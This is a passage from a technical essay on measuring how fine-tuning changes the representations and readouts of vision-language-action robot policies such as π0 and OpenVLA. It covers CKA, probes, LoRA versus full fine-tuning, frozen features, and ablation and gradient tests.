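
That tolerance is useful, but it means the score can't show whether an unchanged readout would still work. The artificial cases below assume uncorrelated features and a linear readout that training did not change.

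| Change to the activations | CKA | Effect on the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation changes sign | 1 | Responds in the opposite direction |
| One of two features disappears; it had 1% of the other's variance | 0.99995 | Loses that feature, which might be the gripper's state |
| One of ten equally strong features becomes ten times larger; the readout ignores it | 0.34 | None |

Strong features dominate the score, whether or not the policy uses them. Since the tuned model began as a copy of the original, one can also directly measure the distance between corresponding activations, which would detect the sign change in the first row.

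Small samples inflate CKA. With $n$ frames and $d$ features, two unrelated random matrices have a CKA of about $d/(d+n)$, which is 0.95 for 100 frames and 2,048 features. The inflation is smaller for real activations, which usually vary along fewer directions. An easy control is to shuffle the rows of one matrix and recompute the score. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of the inner workings of VLAs, reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of π0.5's action expert and 0.02 after shuffling.

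The same study compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT on the same simulated tasks and found that the early and middle layers stayed nearly the same, with the change concentrated in the final third of the backbone. The upstream rule doesn't guarantee this similarity, because the two models differ in their attention mask as well as their weights. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't imply a large change.

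Rank alone does not determine how far a model's representations drift. *SliceFine* (2025), which trains small slices of a language model's weights, reports the CKA between the tuned and original models at each layer for ranks from 1 to 7. The tuned models stayed close to the original even at the higher ranks when the task was to recognise paraphrases or duplicate questions, but their upper layers drifted further as the rank rose when the task was to judge sentiment or grammar.

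In robot policies, the part that changes most can also depend on the model. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained vision-language model, the robot-trained policy and the version tuned for a particular benchmark. In π0.5 the instruction tokens changed most, while in OpenVLA the image tokens and the joint average did. The study also blocked attention between groups of tokens to see which routes the policies need. When π0.5's action tokens could no longer attend to the instruction, success changed by at most 1.5 points on three of the four sets of LIBERO tasks, but fell from 93.5% to 39.0% on the long tasks of LIBERO-10. On those three sets, the action expert hardly needed direct access to the activations that had changed most. Those changes could still matter indirectly, because the instruction also shapes the image tokens. Blocking the exchange between instruction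 and image tokens cut success on one set of tasks from 96% to 11.5%.

### A policy that looked stable on familiar frames

Ruiz and colleagues give the clearest warning about relying on familiar inputs. They taught π0 the ten tasks in each LIBERO group one after another, mixing stored frames from earlier tasks into every batch. They added LoRA adapters of rank 16 to the language model and rank 32 to the action expert, and trained the whole vision encoder.

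On the original scenes, the policy forgot almost nothing. The average drop in success after the policy learned a task ranged from −3.6 points (an improvement) to 2.6 points, and CKA showed little drift in any part of the model. On the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, the average drop for the same tasks was between 16 and 48 points, and success often fell to nearly zero after only one or two further tasks.

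The backbone's final activations had drifted only slightly more on the altered scenes than on the original ones, even though the robot now usually failed on the altered scenes. The vision encoder's drift differed by at most 0.02 between the two kinds of scene. The action expert showed the largest difference, but its activations at the first refinement step still contain much of the starting noise. Anyone who checked only the backbone on training scenes would have concluded that little had changed.

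The vision encoder, the one large part trained in full, appears to have drifted least. If so, the number of trained parameters was a poor guide to where the representation changed. But changes in earlier parts also carry through to later ones, and the scores are uncertain. Ruiz and colleagues computed CKA separately for each episode, which gives at most 44 vectors in the shortest tasks. Their vision vectors are longer because they join the features from each camera, which could inflate the vision scores more than the others. The experiment used one model and one random seed.

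### Old probes and new probes

A probe tests for something specific, such as an object's position, which CKA can miss if the feature is weak. If a new probe trained on the tuned model succeeds, the information is still there. Applying the original probe without retraining is a stricter test, because it also requires the information to lie along the same direction as in the original model.

Ruiz and colleagues used this distinction to compare original and altered scenes within each checkpoint. Their probes predicted the positions of the gripper and the manipulated object, scored by

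$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

Probes trained on the original scenes did badly on altered ones. For object position, the median $R^2$ was −1.32 in the backbone and −3.33 in the expert, far worse than predicting the mean. Much of the information was still decodable, since probes trained on the altered scenes did better in most cases. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the information no longer matched the form the rest of the policy relies on.

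A constant offset in a probe's predictions can also make $R^2$ negative, even when the predictions track the object perfectly. If they are all 1.5 standard deviations too high, for example, $R^2$ is $1-1.5^2=-1.25$. Reporting the correlation as well would distinguish such an offset from a real change of direction.

A probe may also fail because it is too simple. Lin and colleagues froze a vision-language model and trained only an action head on its features. With the same features, a small network succeeded in 1.0% of attempts on LIBERO-10 and a larger diffusion-based expert succeeded in 43.8%. The small network's low score is therefore weak evidence of what the features contain.

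### Attention, probes and visual knowledge in OpenVLA

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) used several checks to test whether action training damages what a policy inherited from its vision-language model. The first compared attention maps, which show which parts of an image a token draws on. When asked about an object, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL attended sharply to it in its middle layers, while a tuned OpenVLA spread its attention over the background and other objects. But OpenVLA was not built from Qwen2.5-VL, so some of the difference may have existed before any robot training.

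Attention focused on relevant parts of the image isn't a measure of a policy's competence either. In Shi and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-10, OpenVLA's most attended image patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. Yet OpenVLA succeeded in 58.0% of attempts and π0.5 in 93.5%.

For photographs of cups, bottles and knives, Kachaev and colleagues plotted the activations for the object's name in two dimensions. The three objects formed separate clusters in Prismatic, the model underlying OpenVLA, but overlapped in OpenVLA. The plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, and the researchers treat the plots only as illustrations.

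Their numerical evidence comes from a linear probe that sorts images into 100 everyday categories. They tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, using rank-32 LoRA on every linear layer. Tuning lowered the probe's accuracy from 79.88% to 77.48%. LoRA therefore did not fully preserve the visual features, but most of the category information remained decodable. They did not run the same probe after full fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show which method degrades the features more.

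Their VL-Think tests measure how much knowledge of symbols and signs is retained. In a simulated scene, several boards show different pictures, and the robot has to put a carrot on the one named in the instruction. The vision-language model is instead asked whether it sees the named board and, if so, where. Each score is the share of correct trials.

| Concept | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA tuned with alignment |
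|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow direction | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Laundry symbols | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Odd or even numbers | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Public signs | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Weather icons | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

OpenVLA matched its base model only on colour, perhaps because robot demonstrations often mention colours. Its losses on the other concepts reflect all of its robot training, much of which came before any LoRA run. They may also overstate what the model forgot, since answering a question and moving a carrot are different tests. A policy could recognise the yield sign and still fail to use the word to direct its arm.

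The same ambiguity affects an experiment in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They trained a robot to pick up a green mug, then asked for a pink one. The robot reached for the green mug 90% of the time, and they infer that training had erased colour from the backbone. Training may instead have taught the policy to ignore the colour word and left the mugs' colours as decodable as before. A colour probe on the image tokens would help distinguish these two explanations.

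### Training against drift

Kachaev and colleagues' remedy, visual alignment, adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\!\big(P(h_j),\,z_j\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the policy's activation for image patch $j$ at layer 16 of 32, and $z_j$ is the feature that C-RADIOv3, a separate, frozen image model, computes for the same patch. The network $P$ converts between their different vector lengths, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Keeping $P$ fixed worked better than training it. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that a trainable $P$ learns to match the image model's features by itself, which leaves the policy's activations uncorrected.

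With alignment, average success rose from 0.53 to 0.61 on new objects and instructions, from 0.66 to 0.72 on visual changes, and from 0.33 to 0.39 on changed positions. It fell from 0.23 to 0.20 when the object moved during the task. Freezing the vision encoder instead left success at 0.05 or below in every test.

The probe's accuracy rose from 79.88% before tuning to 82.13% after it. The aligned policy's features therefore changed, moving towards those of C-RADIOv3, which scores 87.31% on the same probe. A higher probe score can thus accompany a large change in representations, and someone hoping to reuse an old analysis of OpenVLA might find the aligned version no easier to work with.

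Dalal and colleagues run a frozen copy of the original backbone on each training batch and penalise the squared difference between its activations and those of the trained backbone, at every layer and for every image and instruction token. A second loss trains the backbone to name the direction of the upcoming movement. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with swapped objects, new positions and reworded instructions, their policy averaged 71.9%, compared with 61.0% for the VLA-Adapter policy they built on and 43.1% for that policy with a frozen backbone. Their version of Huang and colleagues' MAPS, which limits changes in the weights, reached 64.9%. Because their own method also includes the direction loss, this comparison alone doesn't show that limiting changes in activations works better than limiting changes in weights. They added the activation penalty even though they used rank-64 LoRA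 in these simulations, so they did not rely on low rank alone to prevent drift.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning before robot training

Lin and colleagues make the most extensive case that LoRA is the gentler method. They first train a vision-language model on 800,000 questions about images, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The questions come from one of seven areas, such as "grounding" (pointing to the object or region that a phrase describes) or "egocentric understanding" (what the hand is holding or could reach). They then turn each resulting model into a robot policy and train all the policies on the same demonstrations with the same settings, so differences in success should come from the earlier training.

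The table shows success rates for three of the areas. "None" means the model skipped the first stage. LIBERO-10 has ten long tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa has 24 household tasks for a simulated humanoid.

| Model | Questions | LIBERO-10: none | LoRA | Full | RoboCasa: none | LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Grounding | 92.4 | 95.6 | 90.5 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 45.0 |
| | Egocentric | 92.4 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 43.5 |
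| | Action tokens | 92.4 | 95.4 | 88.8 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Grounding | 93.2 | 95.2 | 89.1 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 44.1 |
| | Egocentric | 93.2 | 94.6 | 88.4 | 48.8 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| | Action tokens | 93.2 | 94.1 | 87.6 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Grounding | 90.1 | 90.7 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 39.8 |
| | Egocentric | 90.1 | 89.2 | 84.0 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 37.2 |
| | Action tokens | 90.1 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |

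LoRA beat full fine-tuning in all 18 comparisons, but in seven of them it did worse than skipping the first stage, five times with PaliGemma2 and twice with the smaller Qwen model. Lin and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps when there is a strong representation to preserve. Even the larger Qwen model did worse on a third benchmark, which imitates a real WidowX arm. With the simpler of two action heads, each of the seven areas lowered the model's success rate from 45.8% to between 37.8% and 44.8%.

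An appendix reports LIBERO-10 success when the grounding adapter's update was multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ before being merged into the larger Qwen model. Success was 92.4% at $\lambda=0$, 94.6% at 0.5, 95.6% at 1, 95.0% at 1.5 and 92.7% at 2. Doubling the update removed nearly all its benefit, although the number of trained parameters stayed the same. With 1,500 attempts per score, the drop from $\lambda=1$ to 1.5 could be chance, but the drop from 1 to 2 is unlikely to be.

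Another appendix reports retained skill as scores on MMBench and MMStar, two general tests of image understanding. Another language model gives the learning score, out of 10, by rating answers to new questions like those in the first stage.

| First stage, Qwen3-VL-4B | Learning score | MMBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Grounding, LoRA | 5.6 | 84.6 | 62.4 |
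| Grounding, full | 6.8 | 68.2 | 42.1 |
| Egocentric, LoRA | 5.1 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Egocentric, full | 7.2 | 68.5 | 40.3 |

This is better evidence of preservation than robot success, and the difference is large. The comparison has a problem, though, because LoRA learned less as well as forgetting less. Both methods used the same learning rate, which changes a model less under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, so a full run that was shorter or used a lower learning rate might have kept more of the old skills. A fairer test would stop full fine-tuning when its grounding score reached 5.6 and compare the models then. The LoRA runs also trained the last quarter of the vision encoder's layers in full, so they don't isolate the effect of low rank.

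Test scores can also fall when a model's representations are intact. For example, a model trained to answer with image coordinates may give coordinates when MMBench expects a letter. Shi and colleagues raise this problem for language tests of tuned policies, which can answer poorly because they use the wrong output format rather than because they perceive poorly.

These results make it likely that one round of LoRA, at ordinary settings, preserves more of a vision-language model's general ability than one round of full fine-tuning. They are only indirect evidence about whether the activations changed, since features can become more useful by changing. Lin and colleagues saved the original, LoRA-tuned and fully tuned models, so a direct test is possible. Comparing them using CKA and probes trained on the original model would show where each tuned model's activations had changed.

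### Two rounds of LoRA

Lin and colleagues' best RoboCasa result used LoRA twice. They trained one adapter on grounding and egocentric questions, merged it into the model, and then trained a rank-64 adapter on AgiBot-World, a large dataset of robot demonstrations. After the usual policy training, the policy succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, compared with 49.5% for one built directly on the original model. One round of LoRA on AgiBot-World alone reached 54.0%, so most of the gain came from the robot data. With 3,600 attempts per score, the remaining 1.2 points are about one standard error of the difference. Full fine-tuning on the same robot data reached 52.0%. But when image questions were mixed into the robot data, full fine-tuning did slightly better than rank-64 LoRA, at 53.2% against 52.4%.

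This result does not necessarily conflict with Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that language models forgot earlier tasks faster when each new LoRA adapter was merged before the next, because the two experiments measured different things. Lin and colleagues tested performance on the final robot tasks, not whether the model could still answer grounding questions after training on the robot data. The first adapter may have given the second a better starting point even if the model later lost much of what it had learned with the first. They also merged only one adapter before training the next, whereas the language models went through six tasks in sequence.

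A laboratory planning several rounds can check for such losses by running the same recorded inputs and old-task tests after every merge. It should compare each new model with both the original and its immediate predecessor.

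## Testing whether a new readout uses frozen features differently

If a run trained only the action expert of a π0-type policy, comparing backbone activations on fixed inputs will show no change. The robot may still behave quite differently, because training has changed how the expert turns those activations into movement. Detecting this requires tests that run the action expert as well as the backbone.

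### Two features and three readouts

Suppose a frozen backbone reduces each scene to two features, $h = (\text{red}, \text{left})$. The first is 1 if the object on the table is red and −1 if it is blue. The second is 1 if the object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. A linear readout computes the action

$$a = w \cdot h = w_1\,\text{red} + w_2\,\text{left}$$

and the gripper approaches the object if $a$ is positive and backs away if it is negative.

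| Scene | $h$ | $w = (1, 0)$ | $w = (-1, 0)$ | $w = (0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, left | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red, right | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue, left | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, right | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The original policy has $w = (1, 0)$, so it approaches red objects and ignores their position. Changing $w$ to (−1, 0) reverses every action. Changing it to (0, 1) makes the robot approach anything on the left, so a feature that had no effect before now determines the action. In both cases $h$ is unchanged in every scene, so CKA between the original and tuned features is exactly 1, and a probe for colour or position gives the same outputs.

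Comparing actions can also miss the change if the features always vary together in the test scenes. If every recorded red object was on the left and every blue one on the right, $w = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$ produce identical actions on all the recordings. Training on those recordings can't distinguish the two rules either. The actions differ only when the pattern is broken, such as when a red object is on the right, so the test set needs scenes in which the features vary independently.

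### Decodable information and used information

Probes can't detect a change in the readout because they bypass it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of work on language models, describes this as a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe separately, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what the model does with the activations. He cites an experiment in which probes could sometimes decode a linguistic property that couldn't help the models with their task, because it had the same value in every example of their training data.

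In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses particular information. They removed the information and measured how much worse the model performed.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the directions used by this classifier disappear.
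3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing any directions can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

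| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
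| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily decode phrase boundaries from BERT, but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes it in earlier layers and no longer needs it at the output. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal.

The result also depended on the task. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so information that is useless to a readout in one setting can be slightly useful in another. If a robot policy is given a new action expert, an earlier finding that the policy ignored a feature would need retesting, even though the probe for that feature still works.

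The method removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. A nonlinear readout could still use whatever remains, so finding no damage is weaker evidence when the readout is a large action expert than when it is a single output layer.

### What a flexible readout can build from fixed features

π0's action expert attends to the backbone at every layer, so it can combine detail from early layers with more abstract features from later ones. When the backbone is frozen, its keys and values are fixed functions of the input. Training the expert changes its queries, and therefore which tokens it draws on, as well as all the processing that follows. In designs that use cross-attention, such as GR00T's, the action module can also have its own trained matrices for turning backbone outputs into keys and values.

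In the two-feature example, a nonlinear readout could compute $a = \text{red} \times \text{left}$, so that the robot approaches red objects on the left and blue objects on the right. The best linear classifier gets only three of the four scenes right under this rule. A network with one small hidden layer can compute it exactly, for instance as $|\text{red} + \text{left}| - 1$. A linear probe for "object to approach" would therefore do poorly on the frozen features, although they contain all the information the policy uses.

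Belinkov describes a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes, because a complex one may infer things that the network never uses. Others argue that only the most powerful probe gives a good estimate of the information present. The more powerful probe is the better guide to what a new expert could learn from a frozen backbone, provided that it is tested on new scenes.

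No readout can recover information that the features lack. If two scenes $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the same features, then for any readout $g$

$$h(x_1) = h(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(h(x_1)) = g(h(x_2))$$

If a frozen backbone gives identical activations whether a bolt is seated or sits a millimetre too high, the expert can't tell from the image which case it is seeing. π0's expert also receives the joint angles, which might help if the gripper is holding the bolt, but not if the bolt is lying on the table. Training can be difficult even if the activations differ slightly, because the expert has to amplify a weak signal along with the noise, which may take more demonstrations than anyone has recorded. This may be one reason why frozen backbones often do badly on new robots.

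A policy can also fail to use something that its original vision-language model knew. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, asked a simulated arm to place a cube on one of three emoji cards named in the instruction. Emojis are common on the web but almost absent from robot data. From the original model's descriptions, one could pick out the right emoji among three in 89% of tests with emojis reserved for evaluation. They then split each policy's success rate into two factors:

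$$\text{overall success} = \text{execution} \times \text{recognition}$$

Execution is the share of attempts in which the cube lands on any card, and recognition is how often that card is the right one. A π0-style policy with full robot pretraining and full fine-tuning had high execution but poor recognition. Training only the action expert in the last stage improved recognition slightly, but the resulting policy did poorly even on emoji combinations from its own demonstrations. Policies tuned directly from the vision-language model could exceed 90% recognition.

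The original model therefore had the knowledge, but the robot-pretrained policy didn't act on it. Robot pretraining may have erased it from the backbone, or left it in a form that the expert didn't learn to use. A probe for emoji identity on the frozen backbone would help distinguish these possibilities.

### When training only the readout generalises better

The best-known evidence for training only the readout comes from image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training a new final linear layer on frozen features. The researchers tested each classifier on images like those in its training set and on ten datasets that differed from them. For example, one classifier was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

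| Training | Accuracy on familiar kinds of image | Accuracy on the ten shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Final layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Final layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small calculation shows how full fine-tuning can do harm. The input is $(x_1, x_2)$ and the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The model computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a readout weight $v$. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the new readout starts at $v = 0$. All the fine-tuning examples have $x_2 = 0$.

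If only the readout is trainable, it reaches $v = 1$ and the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning also adjusts $b_1$, but it never changes $b_2$, because no training example involves $x_2$. With very small training steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, which gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The fully fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly but gives 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

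Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The features change for inputs like the training data but stay the same for other inputs, and a single readout has to work for both. Training the readout first helps because fine-tuning then needs to change the features less. In one of their tests, the features changed less than a tenth as much with this order as in ordinary fine-tuning. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* raises a similar concern about gradients from a randomly initialised action expert.

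The advantage of frozen features depended on their quality and on how much the test images differed from the training images. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets most similar to the training data, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker. Kumar and colleagues also prove, for linear models, that if the correct rule depends on information missing from the pretrained features, fine-tuning fits familiar data better than training the readout alone. A backbone that lacks details needed for manipulation meets this condition, so these results are no reason to expect a frozen backbone to work on an unfamiliar robot.

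### Old concepts connected to new classes

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined how features and outputs change when CLIP is adapted to a new classification task. They used MaPLe, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains extra vectors that enter the image and text encoders alongside the ordinary tokens. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the second-to-last layer of the original image encoder and applied it to both the original and adapted models. For each image class, they counted how many features were prominent in both models and how many were prominent in only one.

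The table shows averages per class for four of the eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Prominent in both | Prominent only before | Prominent only after | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Human actions | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

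Accuracy on flowers rose by almost 32 points, while the prominent features barely changed. Lim and colleagues also replaced the layer's activations with a reconstruction that used only a limited number of the top features for each class. MaPLe classified images more accurately than CLIP from the same number of features, and it was sometimes right where CLIP was wrong from the same set. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to new classes. Satellite images were the main exception, with about four newly prominent features per class.

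This is close to the two-feature example, but the image features weren't strictly frozen. MaPLe's extra vectors enter before the layer the SAE is applied to, so that layer's activations could shift. The SAE also represents both models using directions found in the original, so it may miss a new direction. A feature can also be prominent in both models even though its strength changes.

Calling these features "concepts" adds another uncertainty. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that standard interpretability measures for vision SAEs correlate neither with one another nor with a score of how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its written description. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues checked that score in a user study. Lim and colleagues' counts don't depend on labels, because they track the same numbered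 features in both models, but any account of what the shared features mean does.

### A correction network on a frozen robot policy

In *Dejavu*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) leave an entire VLA frozen and train a separate network to correct its actions. If the policy proposes $a^{(0)}$, the robot executes

$$a = a^{(0)} + \Delta a$$

The correction $\Delta a$ depends on the policy's visual features, its proposed action and a similar moment retrieved from a bank of earlier attempts. Training rewards the network when the next camera image resembles what came next in the retrieved attempt. For the same input, every activation inside the original policy stays the same.

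The baselines help separate a new use of old features from the effect of the memories. One adds a learned correction without memories, and another copies the action from the most similar stored moment. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | Frozen policy alone | Copying stored actions | Correction without memories | Correction with memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.5% | 73.2% | 79.2% | 87.0% |
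| GO-1, LIBERO | 94.7% | 92.1% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| GO-1, four tasks on a real robot | 25.8% | 18.2% | 31.2% | 70.2% |

On the real robot, success rose by 44 points although nothing inside GO-1 changed. The correction without memories, which is the closest case to a new readout of frozen features, added only 5.4 points, so better use of what GO-1 already represented can't explain most of the improvement. The memories are a likely source of the rest, but the baseline also lacked the similarity reward, so the table doesn't isolate the memories' effect.

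The bank also makes this policy hard to audit. Wu and colleagues add successful attempts to the bank during use without updating any weights, so the same checkpoint can respond differently to the same scene a week later. Anyone comparing two versions needs a copy of the bank as well as the weights.

### A frozen action network with new inputs

The opposite arrangement freezes the action network and trains everything that feeds it. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze, Share, Shrink*, tried this with Diffusion Policy, which generates robot actions by removing noise step by step but has no large vision-language model. They first trained the action network on arm movements alone, without images or task labels, then froze it and trained new image encoders and the connections that carry the encoders' output into the action network.

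One version makes those connections by modulation. A separate trained network uses the image features to rescale and shift the frozen network's activations, much as OpenVLA-OFT+ does with the instruction. This design used the same frozen network for every task. It averaged 62.2% on eight simulated tasks from the MimicGen benchmark and 76.8% on LIBERO, compared with 63.6% and 79.3% when everything was trained. A frozen network with random weights scored zero on MimicGen, so the movement training was essential.

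A transformer version that received image features through cross-attention fell from 60.4% to 19.4% on MimicGen and from 76.4% to 5.9% on LIBERO. Zhou and colleagues tried seven kinds of connection on the same transformer to check whether the connection or the architecture caused the drop.

| Connection | Everything trained | Action network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation, AdaLN-Zero | 64.0% | 64.5% |
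| Modulation, adaRMSNorm | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| Modulation, FiLM | 59.5% | 51.8% |
| Adding the features directly | 57.0% | 45.3% |
| Cross-attention | 61.3% | 19.8% |
| Extra tokens at the start of the sequence | 56.3% | 19.5% |

Each row comes from a single random seed, but the gap between modulation and the two token-based methods is very large. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the location of the trainable parts. Modulation computes the scale and shift outside the frozen network, so training can still adjust how images affect the network. In cross-attention, the matrices that read the image features are part of the frozen network and remain suited to first-stage inputs.

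The same frozen weights can therefore be used in eight different tasks, none of which they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues do not conclude that the frozen network performs most of the computation, because success rates don't show how the computation is divided. They also did not test a full VLA. π0's expert receives images through attention, so freezing it and retraining the backbone may cause a similar collapse, but the expert's pretraining with real images could make it more adaptable than their transformer.

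### Removing or swapping one feature

With a frozen backbone, one can make exactly the same change to the features that both readouts receive. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1 that encodes a property, found with a probe or an SAE, and let $\mu$ be the average activation. Ablation replaces the component along $d$ with its average:

$$h' = h - \big(d\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,d$$

The test should compare the signed difference $a(h') - a(h)$ under the old and new readouts, in physical units such as millimetres of hand movement. For the two-feature policy, removing colour from scenes with a red object gives the following changes.

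| Readout | Change in action, object on the left | Change in action, object on the right |
|---|---|---|
| $w = (1, 0)$ | −1 | −1 |
| $w = (-1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $w = (0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\text{red} \times \text{left}$ | −1 | 1 |

Comparing only the size of the change would miss the reversal in the second row, and averaging over positions would make the last readout appear not to depend on colour.

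Patching replaces the component with its value from another scene instead of the average. If $h_B$ is the activation from the same scene with a blue cup instead of a red one, the patched activation is $h + (d\cdot(h_B - h))\,d$. This keeps the feature at a value that the backbone produces, whereas ablation can create combinations that neither expert has received as input. Steering experiments on VLAs use similar edits to strengthen or suppress a feature.

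In π0, information flows only from the backbone to the expert, which makes the test fairly cheap:

1. Choose recorded frames in which the property varies independently of the others.
2. Run the frozen backbone once per frame and save the keys and values from every layer.
3. Train probes on the saved keys and values, and remove or patch the property at every layer where they can decode it.
4. Give the original and edited copies to both experts, with the same joint angles and starting noise, and record the actions.
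5. Repeat with the same number of random directions, chosen to remove a similar amount of variance.

Editing one layer is not enough, because the expert may get the same information from another. A single layer can also hold several copies of that information, so Elazar and colleagues kept training new classifiers until none succeeded. If the edit uses an SAE, the baseline should be the SAE's full reconstruction rather than the original activations. In Lim and colleagues' test on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, reconstruction lowered CLIP's accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8% even with no features removed.

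### Comparing gradients

The gradient $\partial a/\partial h$ measures how much each part of the action would respond to a tiny change in each feature. For a linear readout, it is $w$. In the two-feature example, the cosine between the old and new gradients is −1 after the reversal and 0 after the switch from colour to position.

For a large expert, the gradient differs from scene to scene. The readout $\text{red} \times \text{left}$ has a gradient of 1 with respect to colour when the object is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, so the gradient averages to zero over scenes. Comparing the two experts frame by frame and averaging afterwards is therefore better. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's typical variation puts strong and weak features on the same scale.

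Gradients can screen thousands of features in far fewer runs than ablation, but they measure only the effects of tiny changes. For example, if an expert closes the gripper once a signal passes a threshold, the gradient may be almost zero on either side of the threshold. It makes sense to use gradients first to find features whose role seems to have changed, and then ablate or patch those features.

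Code from an insulated training recipe includes a gradient stop, which makes the computed gradient zero even for features the expert depends on heavily. This analysis therefore requires removing the stop.

### Comparing attention

For each layer of a π0-type expert, one can record how attention is spread over the camera images, the instruction and the expert's own tokens. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the weights that the old and new experts give to token $i$, half the sum of $|p_i - q_i|$ is 0 when they attend identically and 1 when they attend to entirely different tokens. Plotting this by layer shows, for example, whether a new expert has shifted from the wrist camera to the main camera, or from late layers to early ones. Comparing layers also requires the size of attention's contribution to the expert's activations, because the weights within each layer always sum to 1.

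Attention shows which tokens an expert gets information from, but not how it uses that information. Two experts could attend only to the red cup and still produce opposite actions if one had the readout (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). Different attention may also leave the action unchanged if several tokens carry the same information.

Blocking attention gives stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues blocked π0.5's action tokens from attending to the instruction, and the same kind of test can be run on the old and new experts with the same recorded frames. If blocking the wrist camera moves the old expert's planned hand position by two millimetres and the new expert's by three centimetres, the new expert depends far more on that camera, even though the backbone encodes its images exactly as before.

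## Checking what the robot does differently

Two policies that differ only slightly on recorded frames can behave very differently in closed loop, or they can both finish the task even if they differ on every frame.

### Action differences on recorded frames

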